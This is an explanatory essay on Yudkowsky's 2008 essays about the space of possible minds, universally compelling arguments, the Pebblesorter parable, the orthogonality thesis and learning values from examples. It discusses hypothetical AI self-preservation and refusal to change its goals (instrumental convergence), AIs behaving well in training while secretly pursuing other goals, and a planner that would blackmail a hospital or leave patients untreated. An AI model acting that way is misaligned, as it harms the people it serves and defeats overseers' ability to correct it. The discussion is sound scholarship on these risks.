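# Yudkowsky's 2008 essays on possible minds, compelling arguments and magical categories

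## The five essays and the range of possible minds

In the summer of 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher, published five short blog essays about non-human minds and why it is hard to build a machine that shares human values. The essays contain parables, jokes and the occasional insult. Writers on the risks of AI were still linking to them in 2026, some to disagree with them.

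Yudkowsky was 28 that summer and a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit he had founded that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute had published his near-book-length treatise *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), and Yudkowsky (2008) had also written a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, from Oxford University Press. The blog, Overcoming Bias, had several authors, chiefly Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute sponsored it. The blog covered human error in general. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2008), in *In What Sense Is "Overcoming Bias" a Good Goal?*, quotes the question on its welcome page: "How can we obtain beliefs closer to reality?"

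*The Design Space of Minds-in-General* appeared on 25 June 2008 and *No Universally Compelling Arguments* the next day. *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* followed on 10 August, *Magical Categories* on 24 August and *Dreams of Friendliness* on 31 August. In 2009 Yudkowsky founded the site Less Wrong, which now hosts the essays and readers' comments from 2008. In 2015 his institute, MIRI, published around 340 of his writings as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (MIRI's announcement of *Rationality*, 2015). The book includes four of the five essays, leaving out *Dreams of Friendliness*, which is about question-answering AI.

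### Three beliefs and four terms

Yudkowsky was writing against beliefs he kept meeting among people who thought about AI. One is that a clever enough AI will find the right values by itself, so nobody needs to put them in. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* he describes people who hope to create an AI "perfectly free" and let it arrive at virtue of its own accord, and he lists his teenage self, "Eliezer1996", among them. *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* is a parable about the same mistake.

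Other people accept that someone has to teach the machine its values, but think a few examples of good and bad things are enough. *Magical Categories* responds to them, and in particular to a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. *Dreams of Friendliness* responds to a third group, who would build an "Oracle AI", a superintelligence that only answers questions, and who tell Yudkowsky that it "wouldn't need any goals at all". If any of these beliefs were true, a builder could skip deciding what the machine should value.

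Yudkowsky calls a machine on which somebody has done that work successfully a Friendly AI. In 2001 he defined the term as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He meant it to cover systems far beyond that point too, so he ruled out any solution that depends on the AI staying limited or believing something false. "Friendly" describes the machine's behavior and does not imply that it has anything like a human instinct for friendship. He did not think a short description of good behavior would serve as a specification. He sometimes summed up his aim as the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but he added that the summary was for fellow humans, who already have the complicated judgment needed to read it correctly.

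A superintelligence is a system far better than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. An optimization process is anything that steers outcomes into a small target among many possibilities. For example, almost every arrangement of the atoms in a bird's wing cannot fly, but natural selection, which does not think, found arrangements that can. Yudkowsky measures the strength of such a process by how small a target it can hit within a large space of designs, and by that measure minds and natural selection are the same kind of process.

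A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, which an agent tries to make as high as it can. An imaginary AI in the pebble parable has a simple one, under which it tries to create as many heaps of 91 pebbles as possible. A world with three such heaps scores 3, even if it also contains a thousand heaps of other sizes. When the AI is unsure what an action will lead to, it weights each possible score by its probability. It therefore prefers an even chance of ten heaps or none, which is worth 5, to a certainty of four. Other facts about the world matter only if they affect the number of heaps.

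### The map

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky says that asking what AIs will be like is a trick question, because it assumes that AIs form a natural class, a group whose members have so much in common that one can learn about some by studying others. Humans are such a class because we share a brain architecture. Sexual reproduction keeps that architecture uniform, because every generation shuffles the genes of two parents, and a complicated organ survives the shuffle only if nearly everyone carries the same genes for it. Nothing comparable makes possible AIs resemble one another, so Yudkowsky compares the term "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck.

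He then asks the reader to imagine a map. All humans fit into a tiny dot. An ellipse around the dot holds transhuman minds, which may be much smarter than us but would still in some sense be people. A wider volume holds posthuman minds, everything that a transhuman might grow up into. The sphere around all of these holds the rest of the minds-in-general, including AIs too odd to count even as posthuman. The sphere sits inside a still larger space of optimization processes. Yudkowsky puts natural selection, as it first began in some tidal pool, near the bottom of that space, below humans.

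The idea of such a space was not new, though Yudkowsky cites nobody for it. The British philosopher Aaron Sloman had published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984. According to the summary in *The Universe of Minds*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014), Sloman thought that the space has many discontinuities, so it is neither a smooth continuum nor a clean split between things with minds and things without. He wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do and then explain the differences by the underlying mechanisms. Murray Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, applied Sloman's phrase to animals, extraterrestrials and AI together. Yudkowsky uses the idea more narrowly, emphasizing the size of the space to stop people from generalizing about minds.

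Some of Yudkowsky's readers in 2008 questioned the idea of a space of possible minds. One, commenting under *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, asked what a mind is supposed to be, complaining that Yudkowsky had said only that a mind is an optimization process, that a human brain counts and that evolution does not. Yudkowsky was also unsure whether to count AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He thought it was arguably too stupid to be called a mind, since it could not recognize itself in a mirror. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, asked for a proof and said he would treat the claim as an opinion until he saw one. The reader who had asked what a mind is suggested dropping the word "mind". Another asked why he should believe that the space exists, and was told that it exists as a useful abstraction, like the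 set of all integers.

That answer seems fair, but Yudkowsky's minds, unlike the integers, have no definition. Yampolskiy later defined a mind as a program that exhibits intelligence when run, so every mind corresponds to a string of binary digits and hence to a whole number. There are infinitely many such minds, because one can copy a mind whose favorite number is N, change the favorite number to N + 1, and repeat. Yampolskiy acknowledges that, by a result in computer science called Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide whether a given program has a property like intelligence, and therefore whether it counts as a mind.

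The other complaint was about Yudkowsky's opening example from biology, ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. It has hardly changed in two billion years, because so many other genes came to depend on it that a mutation would break them all. Yudkowsky argued that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which both have ATP synthase. Phil Goetz agreed that the space of possible minds is very large, but thought this was a bad argument for it. He said ATP synthase is a building block, and life builds very different things from the same blocks, as children do with Lego. He parodied the argument by saying that every English document contains the word "the", so two works of literature from different countries might differ more than *Hamlet* does from a restaurant menu.

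Goetz is right that two things can share a part without being alike as wholes. A defender replied that Yudkowsky's point was about lock-in, meaning that evolution cannot easily replace a part that everything else depends on, whereas an AI designer can start again. This supports the claim Yudkowsky needs, which is that nothing forces all possible AIs to resemble one another. It does not show that the AIs people actually make will differ widely. If a few companies build their systems by similar methods from similar data, those systems could well form a natural class, and studying one could teach us a good deal about the next.

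### Counting minds

Yudkowsky next estimates the number of possible minds, considering only those that can be fully specified in a trillion bits or less, about 125 gigabytes. Three bits can take 2^3 = 8 different patterns, and a trillion bits can take 2^(10^12), a number with some 300 billion digits. This is a rough upper limit, since many of the patterns describe nothing that anyone would call a mind, but the exact figure hardly matters to the argument. A claim that all minds do X is false if even one mind does not do X, so it has about 2^(10^12) chances to be false, while a claim that at least one mind does X has as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky concludes that we should resist saying either that all minds do something or that no minds do.

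It helps to make the "chances" explicit. Let N be the number of minds, and suppose that each of them, independently of the others, has a small probability q of being an exception to some rule. Then the probability that the rule has no exceptions at all is

(1 − q)^N, which is close to e^(−qN).

If q is one in a billion and there are ten billion minds, the rule holds with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. With 2^(10^12) minds, it almost certainly fails unless q is about one in 2^(10^12) or smaller.

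But all of this depends on q being greater than zero. "Every triangle has three sides" covers infinitely many triangles and fails on none of them, because having three sides is part of what "triangle" means. Here q is 0, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so the claim cannot be false however many cases there are.

A reader made nearly this objection some months after the essay came out, with a better example than triangles. No mind specifiable in a trillion bits can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. That claim has 2^(10^12) chances to fail, but we know it never will, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. The reader thought the count is persuasive when X corresponds to a particular bit in the specification, which some minds have set to 1 and others to 0, but unpersuasive for higher-level properties. Willingness to be moved by a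 moral argument is surely a higher-level property.

The essay contains a qualification that meets the objection. Yudkowsky writes that somewhere in the space is at least one mind with "almost any kind of logically consistent property". With that qualification, the argument depends mostly on consistency and very little on the number of possible minds. To use the size of the space against the rule that every brilliant mind is kind, one must first show that a brilliant and unkind mind makes sense, and the number 2^(10^12) doesn't show that. An account of how such a mind would work might help, and Yudkowsky tried to give one the next day.

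People can also easily defend a rule about all minds by building it into the definition of "mind". Yudkowsky says he has seen people argue that anything that doesn't do things their way is "by definition" not a mind, since it is obviously stupid. Such a definition makes the rule true, but refusing to call a machine a mind doesn't change what the machine does.

He thinks people make these generalizations by misusing empathy. They imagine themselves in the unknown mind's place and assume it would do what they would do. Or they imagine a mind doing something, think of reasons they would refuse, and conclude that no such mind could exist, as if a ghost in the machine would review the source code and reject it. He recommends asking what a particular mind would do as a causal result of its makeup. This advice applies to pessimistic predictions as much as to optimistic ones, so it also rules out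 claiming that every superintelligence will be hostile.

### Possible minds and likely minds

Yudkowsky counts each specification of a mind once, but developers are far more likely to build some kinds of mind than others, because they choose an architecture, train or program it for some purpose, discard what doesn't work and copy what does. A mind with property X is possible if at least one specification has X. It is likely to be built if the specifications with X together make up a large share of the probability, given how developers actually work.

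How much of the space of possible minds a kind of mind fills tells us next to nothing about how often we should expect to meet it. Human minds are a dot in Yudkowsky's diagram, yet every mind that has written a book has been human. Similarly, nearly every string of a trillion bits is noise, but no engineer has shipped such a string by accident.

Much of the later argument about these essays depends on which of the two statements somebody has in mind. If you believe that a clever enough AI must arrive at good values, one possible exception proves you wrong, however strange or improbable it is. The orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal, is also a claim about what is possible. But a possible exception doesn't count against the weaker belief that the AIs we build will probably turn out well. To challenge that belief,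 Yudkowsky would need evidence about how people build AI and what their methods tend to produce.

One later reader found the essay annoying for this reason. He wrote that Yudkowsky ignores convergence, the possibility that minds are drawn toward curiosity, altruism and egalitarianism as they grow more intelligent, whatever they started from. Another reader asked for the argument behind this and got a quick sketch, which its author called sleep-deprived, about evolution and repeated games in which cooperation benefits the players. The sketch is a weak argument as it stands, but it is an attempt to predict which minds will actually arise, and counting the possible minds can't refute it.

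## Can every intelligent mind be argued into the same values?

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky argues from how minds work that the idea of a brilliant and unkind mind makes sense. This argument hardly depends on how many minds are possible, and it is better than one based on that number, which could not show that the idea makes sense.

A universally compelling argument is one that every possible mind would accept on hearing it. Yudkowsky starts from the premise that a mind is a physical system, so when it accepts an argument, something physical happens. In his example, a transistor's output goes to +3 volts at time T. He then imagines a second system just like the first, but with a little grey man hidden under a trapdoor beneath the transistor. At time T the man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so this mind does not accept the argument, even though it heard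 the same words and followed the same steps until then. No law of nature forbids such a mind, since the grey man is just a part that somebody built into it.

Anyone who thinks the argument must still convince this mind needs something to stop the grey man. Yudkowsky imagines a little blue woman who was never built into the system but climbs out of nowhere and strangles him because the argument is so compelling.

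For any argument and any mind that accepts it, Yudkowsky describes how to build a mind that doesn't, by changing one part of the first mind and leaving its other abilities alone. This gives him an actual exception, which he could not get by counting possible minds.

The construction also works against good arguments. A grey man can block a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, even though the conclusion is true. So the construction can't show that a moral argument is unsound, or that morality is a matter of taste. Yudkowsky concludes only that validity and objectivity must depend on something other than the power to convince every mind. He allows that some arguments might persuade every neurologically intact human.

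People resist the idea that some minds can't be argued into the same values, Yudkowsky thinks, because they still imagine a ghost in the machine that a good enough argument could persuade to overrule the code. But an AI has nothing besides its code. A programmer could write an AI that reviews its own code and reports faults, but more code would do the reviewing, by standards that also had to come from somewhere.

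One early commenter wanted to give an AI extensive knowledge of what humans think is right and wrong, and let it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code the AI would run to make that judgment, and where that code came from. The commenter replied that if we already knew, the AI would not be smarter than us, and that other code, influenced by data from the world, might write it. That may well be true, but Yudkowsky's point doesn't require us to understand the code. Different code or data could have produced a different standard for judging who is right, and nothing outside the machine would correct that standard.

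### Two minds and a barrel

The same thing happens with ordinary beliefs. Two observers watch somebody draw 4 red balls and 1 white ball from a barrel. One then gives red a probability of 5/7 on the next draw, and the other gives it 2/7. Both follow Bayes's rule, the formula for revising probabilities based on evidence.

The first observer began with no idea what fraction p of the balls was red, and treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For this starting point Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of red after r reds in n draws:

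(r + 1)/(n + 2) = (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7.

The rule comes from averaging p over all its possible values, giving each a weight of p⁴(1 − p), which is proportional to the chance of seeing 4 reds and 1 white if p is the true fraction:

∫p⁵(1 − p)dp ÷ ∫p⁴(1 − p)dp = (1/42) ÷ (1/30) = 5/7, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

Yudkowsky doesn't say what the second observer believed, but this observer could have been certain that the barrel began with 6 red and 6 white balls and that nobody puts a ball back. In that case, 2 red and 5 white balls remain, and the probability of red is 2/7. Each red ball drawn lowers the probability this observer gives to drawing red next.

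Two minds can both apply Bayes's rule correctly and still disagree, because the rule doesn't supply the starting assumptions, called priors, that they reason from. Yudkowsky says many philosophers call Bayesian reasoning arbitrary for this reason. He thinks they are imagining an ideal student who has no assumptions but could still be convinced by an argument, whereas he says that taking away all of a mind's assumptions would leave you with a rock.

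Beliefs about barrels do differ from values in that bets can test them. If nearly all the balls are red, the second observer will keep losing bets, and a designer who wants a working machine will get rid of that prior. But a machine whose goal is to build heaps of 91 pebbles can predict everything correctly and build its heaps without ever losing a bet that would show its goal to be a mistake.

### The Pebblesorters

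*Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* is about a species that lives to build correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones, though its members can't say what makes a heap correct. Their early heaps had only 23 or 29 pebbles. Three thousand years ago a leader named Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers made many more. Over the centuries educated opinion turned against 91, and people scattered all these heaps, even Biko's original heap of 91 different gemstones. Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957. It ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, which persuaded even the side that had favored 1957.

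The correct heaps are the ones with a prime number of pebbles. Biko's number is 7 × 13, so it isn't prime. Neither is 1957, and the philosopher's two heaps settled the matter because they contained its factors, 19 and 103. At least two of Yudkowsky's readers didn't notice the primes at first.

The Pebblesorters are now about to build self-improving AIs. A few philosophers, the Heap Relativists, warn that an AI might decide to make heaps of 8. Most Pebblesorters find this absurd, because they think nothing with a brain the size of a planet could believe that 8 was correct. If Biko had built an AI to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, they say, it would eventually have become smart enough to see its error and rewrite its utility function to favor 101 or 103. As evidence, they point out that better educated civilizations have agreed about larger heaps, while their closest relatives, the Pebpanzees,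 make only heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally an incorrect heap of 9, and fish make none.

But that evidence only shows agreement among creatures that already cared about correct heaps. Intelligence helps them find out which heaps are correct. An AI that wants heaps of 91 would use its intelligence to make more of them.

One commenter objected that a superintelligence would easily notice the primes even if its makers hadn't, so if they programmed it to make "correct" heaps, it would never make one of 8, 9 or 1957. Another replied that nobody doubts such an AI would know what we want, and the problem is that it might not care. A third pointed out that the objector could also tell 8 was incorrect, and asked whether they would now devote their life to sorting pebbles.

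The objection has some merit, but much depends on the condition after "as long as". If the builders manage to tie the AI's goal to their own idea of correctness, its knowledge of primes will help them. Biko's AI has a different goal, so it could learn all about primes, write a good history of Pebblesorter ethics, and go on making heaps of 91.

The parable does make the builders' job look easier than ours. As another commenter said, the Pebblesorters all share one criterion, so better arithmetic would end their disputes, but humans may disagree about what is good even when nobody has made a mistake.

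Yudkowsky returned to the idea in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares of MIRI. One chapter opens with the "Correct-Nest" aliens, bird-like creatures that, according to *Book review If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, care about having 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11 stones in their nests. Such a number feels right to them, as "2 + 2 = 4" does to us.

*IABIED Misc Discussion Thread*, a Less Wrong discussion of the book, quotes the passage that follows the new parable. According to the passage, most alien species would not choose to have a large prime number of stones in their homes, because there are so many other ways to be. Most powerful AIs made by anything like current methods would likewise not choose a future full of happy, free people. The 2008 parable about pebbles illustrated that a clever mind could lack our values, but the 2025 parable about stones supports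 a prediction that most AIs of this kind will lack them.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with possible agents at more or less any point on the graph. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence might therefore want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

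Much of this was already in Yudkowsky's essays, including the idea that human minds form a small cluster in a large space of possible minds, and the warning against imagining ourselves in the machine's place. Bostrom opens with the cluster, and he quotes another 2008 piece by Yudkowsky about old magazine covers showing bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a giant bug would find the women attractive.

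Bostrom mostly added detail about what the thesis does and doesn't require. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also considers David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every moral truth and still not be motivated to act on any of them.

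But the thesis can be true even if Hume was wrong. An AI might have other desires strong enough to outweigh any motivation from its moral beliefs, or it might be highly intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. Bostrom also suggests that an AI might be too alien to have beliefs or desires at all. That is less convincing, since it is hard to see how anything could plan toward an end without something like a desire for it.

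Bostrom paired the thesis with a second one, instrumental convergence, which builds on work by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. Under this second thesis, agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same means, such as staying in existence and keeping their final goals unchanged. In the Pebblesorters' case, an AI that wants heaps of 91 can foresee that rewriting its utility function to favor 103 would lead to fewer heaps of 91, so it has a reason not to make the change. Bostrom admits exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, or because it already wants to become more compassionate.

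Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a wiki that Yudkowsky wrote for, adds the stronger claim that making an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than computing the goal itself. If aliens offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of them. We could do this reasoning without caring about paperclips for their own sake, so a mind that did care about them could do it too.

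### "Every mind" or "every rational mind"?

People who believe in objective morality can accept the grey man without giving up their view. Less Wrong readers argued about this at length in 2013, after one of them pointed out that Yudkowsky's claim also covers mathematics and science. Some possible minds reject modus ponens, the rule that lets you infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A". You can't argue them into accepting it, because the argument would have to use the rule. Lewis Carroll illustrated this difficulty in a comic dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Nobody thinks mathematics is arbitrary for that reason, so the lack of universally compelling moral arguments shouldn't make morality arbitrary either.

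Other readers replied that people use "universal" more narrowly. Someone who says that a proof should convince everybody means every reasonably sane and intelligent mind, not lunatics or pocket calculators. Such minds would presumably all accept relativity eventually, and perhaps they would all come to value kindness too. The grey man example does little to answer this objection, because a mind with a trapdoor in it looks broken rather than sane.

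If "sane" just means accepting the arguments that we accept, the claim becomes true by definition and we learn nothing about machines from it. One reader suggested counting a mind as sane or intelligent enough if it is effective enough in the real world to threaten our values. This test rules out a mind that always expects the future to be unlike the past, but not a capable paperclip maximizer.

So a defender of Yudkowsky's view needs an example of a mind with nothing wrong with it, and a participant in the dispute described one. This system is good at working out which actions lead to which outcomes, and it picks the action that leads to the most paperclips. It can listen to a moral argument and accept every factual premise, but it won't give up on paperclips, because doing so wouldn't lead to more paperclips.

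Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes, can reply that this machine has only one part of rationality. Bostrom discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. He prefers great suffering on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day, although he will mind the Tuesday suffering as much as anyone when it comes. That seems irrational, even if he plans perfectly. Some realists add that an AI clever enough to master calculus, whose truths are not discovered by observation, would also see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

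Bostrom takes no stand on whether Parfit's man is irrational. Even if he is, he could be excellent at prediction and planning, the abilities that would make a machine powerful. And even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, a machine might lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. General intelligence might not provide it. Mistakes in physics lead to failed predictions and mistakes in mathematics lead to contradictions, but a consistent desire for paperclips need not lead to either.

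A realist who wants to rely on this for safety therefore has to show that moral truths exist and that a capable planner would discover them and act on them. One reader of the pebble parable thought there might be an objective basis for morality but had never believed that even a large fraction of minds would find it. Another thought AIs might conclude that morality requires great consideration for other AIs but none for humans, who are slow and stupid by comparison, much as many people exclude animals.

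*Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* makes a smaller claim. It accepts that the gap between "is" and "ought" may prevent moral argument from changing an AI's final goal, but finds this reasoning weak when applied to how the AI pursues that goal. A paperclip maker that has to trade with others has reason to keep its promises, at least while it still needs its trading partners.

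### From possible minds to the ones we build

Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis is about what is logically possible, and does not mean that giving a superintelligence some particular goal would be easy. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people who worry about AI of confusing what is possible with what is likely. According to the paper, they defend the modest claim that high intelligence can go with bad goals, but then rely on the much stronger claim that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, and conclude that a good outcome is extremely unlikely.

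People often fill the gap with a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* explains the reasoning: there are many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. A contributor to the *IABIED Misc Discussion Thread* thought the passage about stones in nests was an argument of this kind. The contributor granted that the count is some reason to worry, because narrow targets are easier to miss, but said it can't show that developers will miss. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book relies on lengthy parables where they expected evidence.

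In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope tried the same form of argument on a question whose answer is known. They were criticizing a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith on AIs that might behave well in training while secretly pursuing other goals. Their example is a neural network learning to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign an answer to every problem, a number with about 430 million digits. Training on 992 problems rules out most of these assignments, but the number left still has about 430 million digits, and nearly all the remaining assignments give wrong answers to almost all new problems. By this counting argument, a trained network should almost never learn to add, but in practice networks do learn to add.

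Ordinary training finds good networks even though bad ones exist. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing poorly on new examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on others. Some were close neighbors of the good networks.

Belrose and Pope say the mistake is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, because the probability you get then depends on how you divide them up. For example, you could give any event a 50% chance by counting only two possibilities, that it happens or that it doesn't.

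Their parody defeats an argument that only counts minds or goals, but it can't show that training will produce good goals. One rejoinder is that memorizing examples and failing on new ones was a real problem until researchers found ways to avoid it, so today's success is weak evidence about a problem that is still unsolved.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that AIs will have a separate slot for goals, whose contents could be changed without affecting anything else. They expect networks to learn many habits from their training data, with "goal" being our word for a pattern in the resulting behavior. If they are right, the way to predict an AI's goals is to look at the behavior in its training data. Bostrom thought that an AI that counts sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That looks doubtful for systems that learn mainly from human writing, which rarely describes people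 with such a goal. Critics add that if these systems form a natural class, it may lie close to humans on Yudkowsky's map of possible minds.

One of Belrose and Pope's own examples is less reassuring than they intend, because the system it describes would leave a patient untreated. A language model proposes plans for a hospital operation, and a second program picks the one it rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. Belrose and Pope say that, given enough plans to choose from, this system would tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than start blackmailing the hospital.

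*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a Less Wrong post of April 2026, raises a different objection. It grants that brilliant paperclip maximizers are possible, that an AI may know what we meant and not care, and that no argument compels every mind, but it denies that we should expect such a goal to last in an AI that reflects on itself, improves itself and has rivals. It argues that "paperclip" is a human-scale concept, so as the AI's understanding of physics changes, it has to keep working out what still counts as one, which takes effort. Rivals that value intelligence for its own sake don't have to do this work, so in the long run they should win. The post takes the underlying idea from the philosopher Nick Land, and it acknowledges that the winners might not care about humans.

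Some commenters were not persuaded. One noted that ants are enormously successful without being clever, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat a few brilliant ones. Another commenter said the thesis was always about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, not which goals competition favors, and that some goals are obviously more likely than others to emerge from competition.

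The post acknowledges that its hardest case is an AI that gets far enough ahead to shut down all its rivals and then keeps its odd goal unchallenged. It answers that controlling everything would be so difficult that the pressure to become more intelligent would continue. That may be so, but an AI can become more intelligent in order to make paperclips, and one with no rivals left could probably spare the extra effort. The post lists findings that would count against its argument, including increasingly capable models that keep exactly to their training targets as their understanding of the world changes, and agents with narrow goals that regularly beat agents built to pursue intelligence.

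## Can an AI learn what we value from examples?

If an intelligent machine won't arrive at good values by itself, somebody has to put them in. Few people think they could write them all down as rules, so an obvious alternative is to let the machine learn them from examples. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin proposed this in 2001. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Builders would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their innate values, so that human happiness rewards the machine and unhappiness punishes it. Hibbard wanted the machines' primary emotion to be "unconditional love for all humans".

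In a draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky asked whether such a recognizer would also respond to a tiny picture of a smiley-face. If so, a superintelligence that valued smiles might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley-faces.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that Yudkowsky contradicted himself in assuming that an AI could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley-face from a human face. He expected machines to recognize human expressions better than people do by the time anyone could build a superintelligence. Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of a "preference for drama over reason", and complained that he had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a machine learns from rewards, with one primitive kind of neural network.

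The two men continued the argument on a mailing list. Yudkowsky granted that a superintelligence could tell a smiley-face from a smiling person, since any program can do that by comparing pixels. He doubted that it would *classify* them as Hibbard hoped. In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) accepted this wording but not the conclusion. He wrote that people agree about classifications well enough to understand one another, so an AI rewarded for agreeing with them will learn to classify as they do. Hardly anyone, he added, thinks a molecular smiley-face is a human.

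By then Hibbard had given up the hard-wiring. He wanted the AI to keep relearning how to recognize people and their emotions, to give unhappiness more weight than happiness, and to work out what makes each person happy in the long term. He asked Yudkowsky to criticize this version instead. Yudkowsky offered a footnote but kept the 2001 paragraph as his example because he thought the later papers had the same problem and explained the idea less clearly.

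### Tanks and clouds

*Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky's longer answer, includes a story in which the US Army wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. It then classified the other 100 photos perfectly. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

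Yudkowsky had heard several versions of the story, sometimes told as fact, but had never found an original source, and he says it may or may not be true. His argument depends only on the mistake being possible. Testing a network on photos kept out of training is a good way to catch one that has merely memorized its examples, but it can't catch a flaw that those photos share with the training photos. Success in training guarantees later success only if the new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

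Hibbard had called the tank network a failure of intelligence. In their exchange, Yudkowsky asked him to suppose that the researchers had wanted to detect cloudy days and the network had learned to detect tanks. The photos and labels would be the same, but the network would now seem stupid for detecting tanks. A network the size of a planet would do no better, since nothing in the photos shows whether the researchers wanted to detect tanks or cloudy days.

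### Counting the concepts

The number of possible concepts makes the problem look worse. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. If a concept is a rule that sorts every image into "yes" or "no", there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts.

Suppose a learner can detect only three yes-or-no features of an object: whether it has a smiling shape, is alive, and is visible to the naked eye. These features allow 2^3 = 8 kinds of object, and a teacher has labeled five of them.

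| Object | Smiling shape | Alive | Visible | Teacher's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling person | yes | yes | yes | smile |
| Frowning person | no | yes | yes | not a smile |
| Car | no | no | yes | not a smile |
| Bacterium | no | yes | no | not a smile |
| Water molecule | no | no | no | not a smile |
| Smiling statue | yes | no | yes | none yet |
| Molecular smiley-face | yes | no | no | none yet |
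| Microscopic smiling creature | yes | yes | no | none yet |

There are 2^8 = 256 ways to sort eight objects into smiles and non-smiles, and each is a possible concept of a smile. The five labels leave three objects unlabeled, so 2^3 = 8 concepts still fit. Half of those eight classify the molecular smiley-face as a smile, and the same is true of the statue and the microscopic creature. Each new label halves the number of concepts that fit, but the rest still split evenly over any unlabeled object. To get down to a single concept for the images, a teacher would have to label all 2^65,536 of them, a number with nearly 20,000 digits.

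The answer depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalization over others that fit its examples equally well. If our learner prefers the rule that mentions the fewest features, it will settle on "has a smiling shape" and count the molecular smiley-face as a smile. But if the teacher adds that the statue is not a smile, the simplest rule that fits becomes "has a smiling shape and is alive", which excludes the molecular smiley-face even though the teacher never mentioned one.

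A few labels can be enough for a learner with a suitable bias, which is also why neural networks learn to add. So we can't conclude from the count alone that Hibbard's machine would fail. But the extra label helped only because the teacher thought of statues, and a superintelligence could make many things its teachers had never thought of.

Yudkowsky may also have underestimated the bias of neural networks. He mocked the idea of making a chess program by showing a network winning and losing sequences of moves, and said that people in the 1950s had wrongly thought AI might be so simple. One of the networks in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo later learned from expert games and then from winning and losing against itself. Without looking ahead, that network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong conventional program. The full AlphaGo also looked ahead, so the idea wasn't quite enough, but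 it was much better than Yudkowsky suggested.

### Categories that depend on what we want

Yudkowsky calls "smile", as Hibbard uses it, an unnatural category, because its boundary depends on what someone values and not only on regularities useful for prediction. Because Hibbard knows what he wants his AI to do, he sees at once that a molecular smiley-face isn't a smile. Someone sorting artworks, though, would probably say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. The correct label for the statue in the table also depends on what the labels are for.

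New technology makes it harder for an AI to learn what we value from examples. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has learned the difference between living and dead people from pictures of Ancient Greeks. It couldn't determine whether ending life support was murder in the case of Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube. No Ancient Greek was kept alive in her condition, so the considerations that matter in her case never affected how anyone labeled the pictures.

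I find this a stronger example than the smiley-face, because the teachers don't know the right label either.

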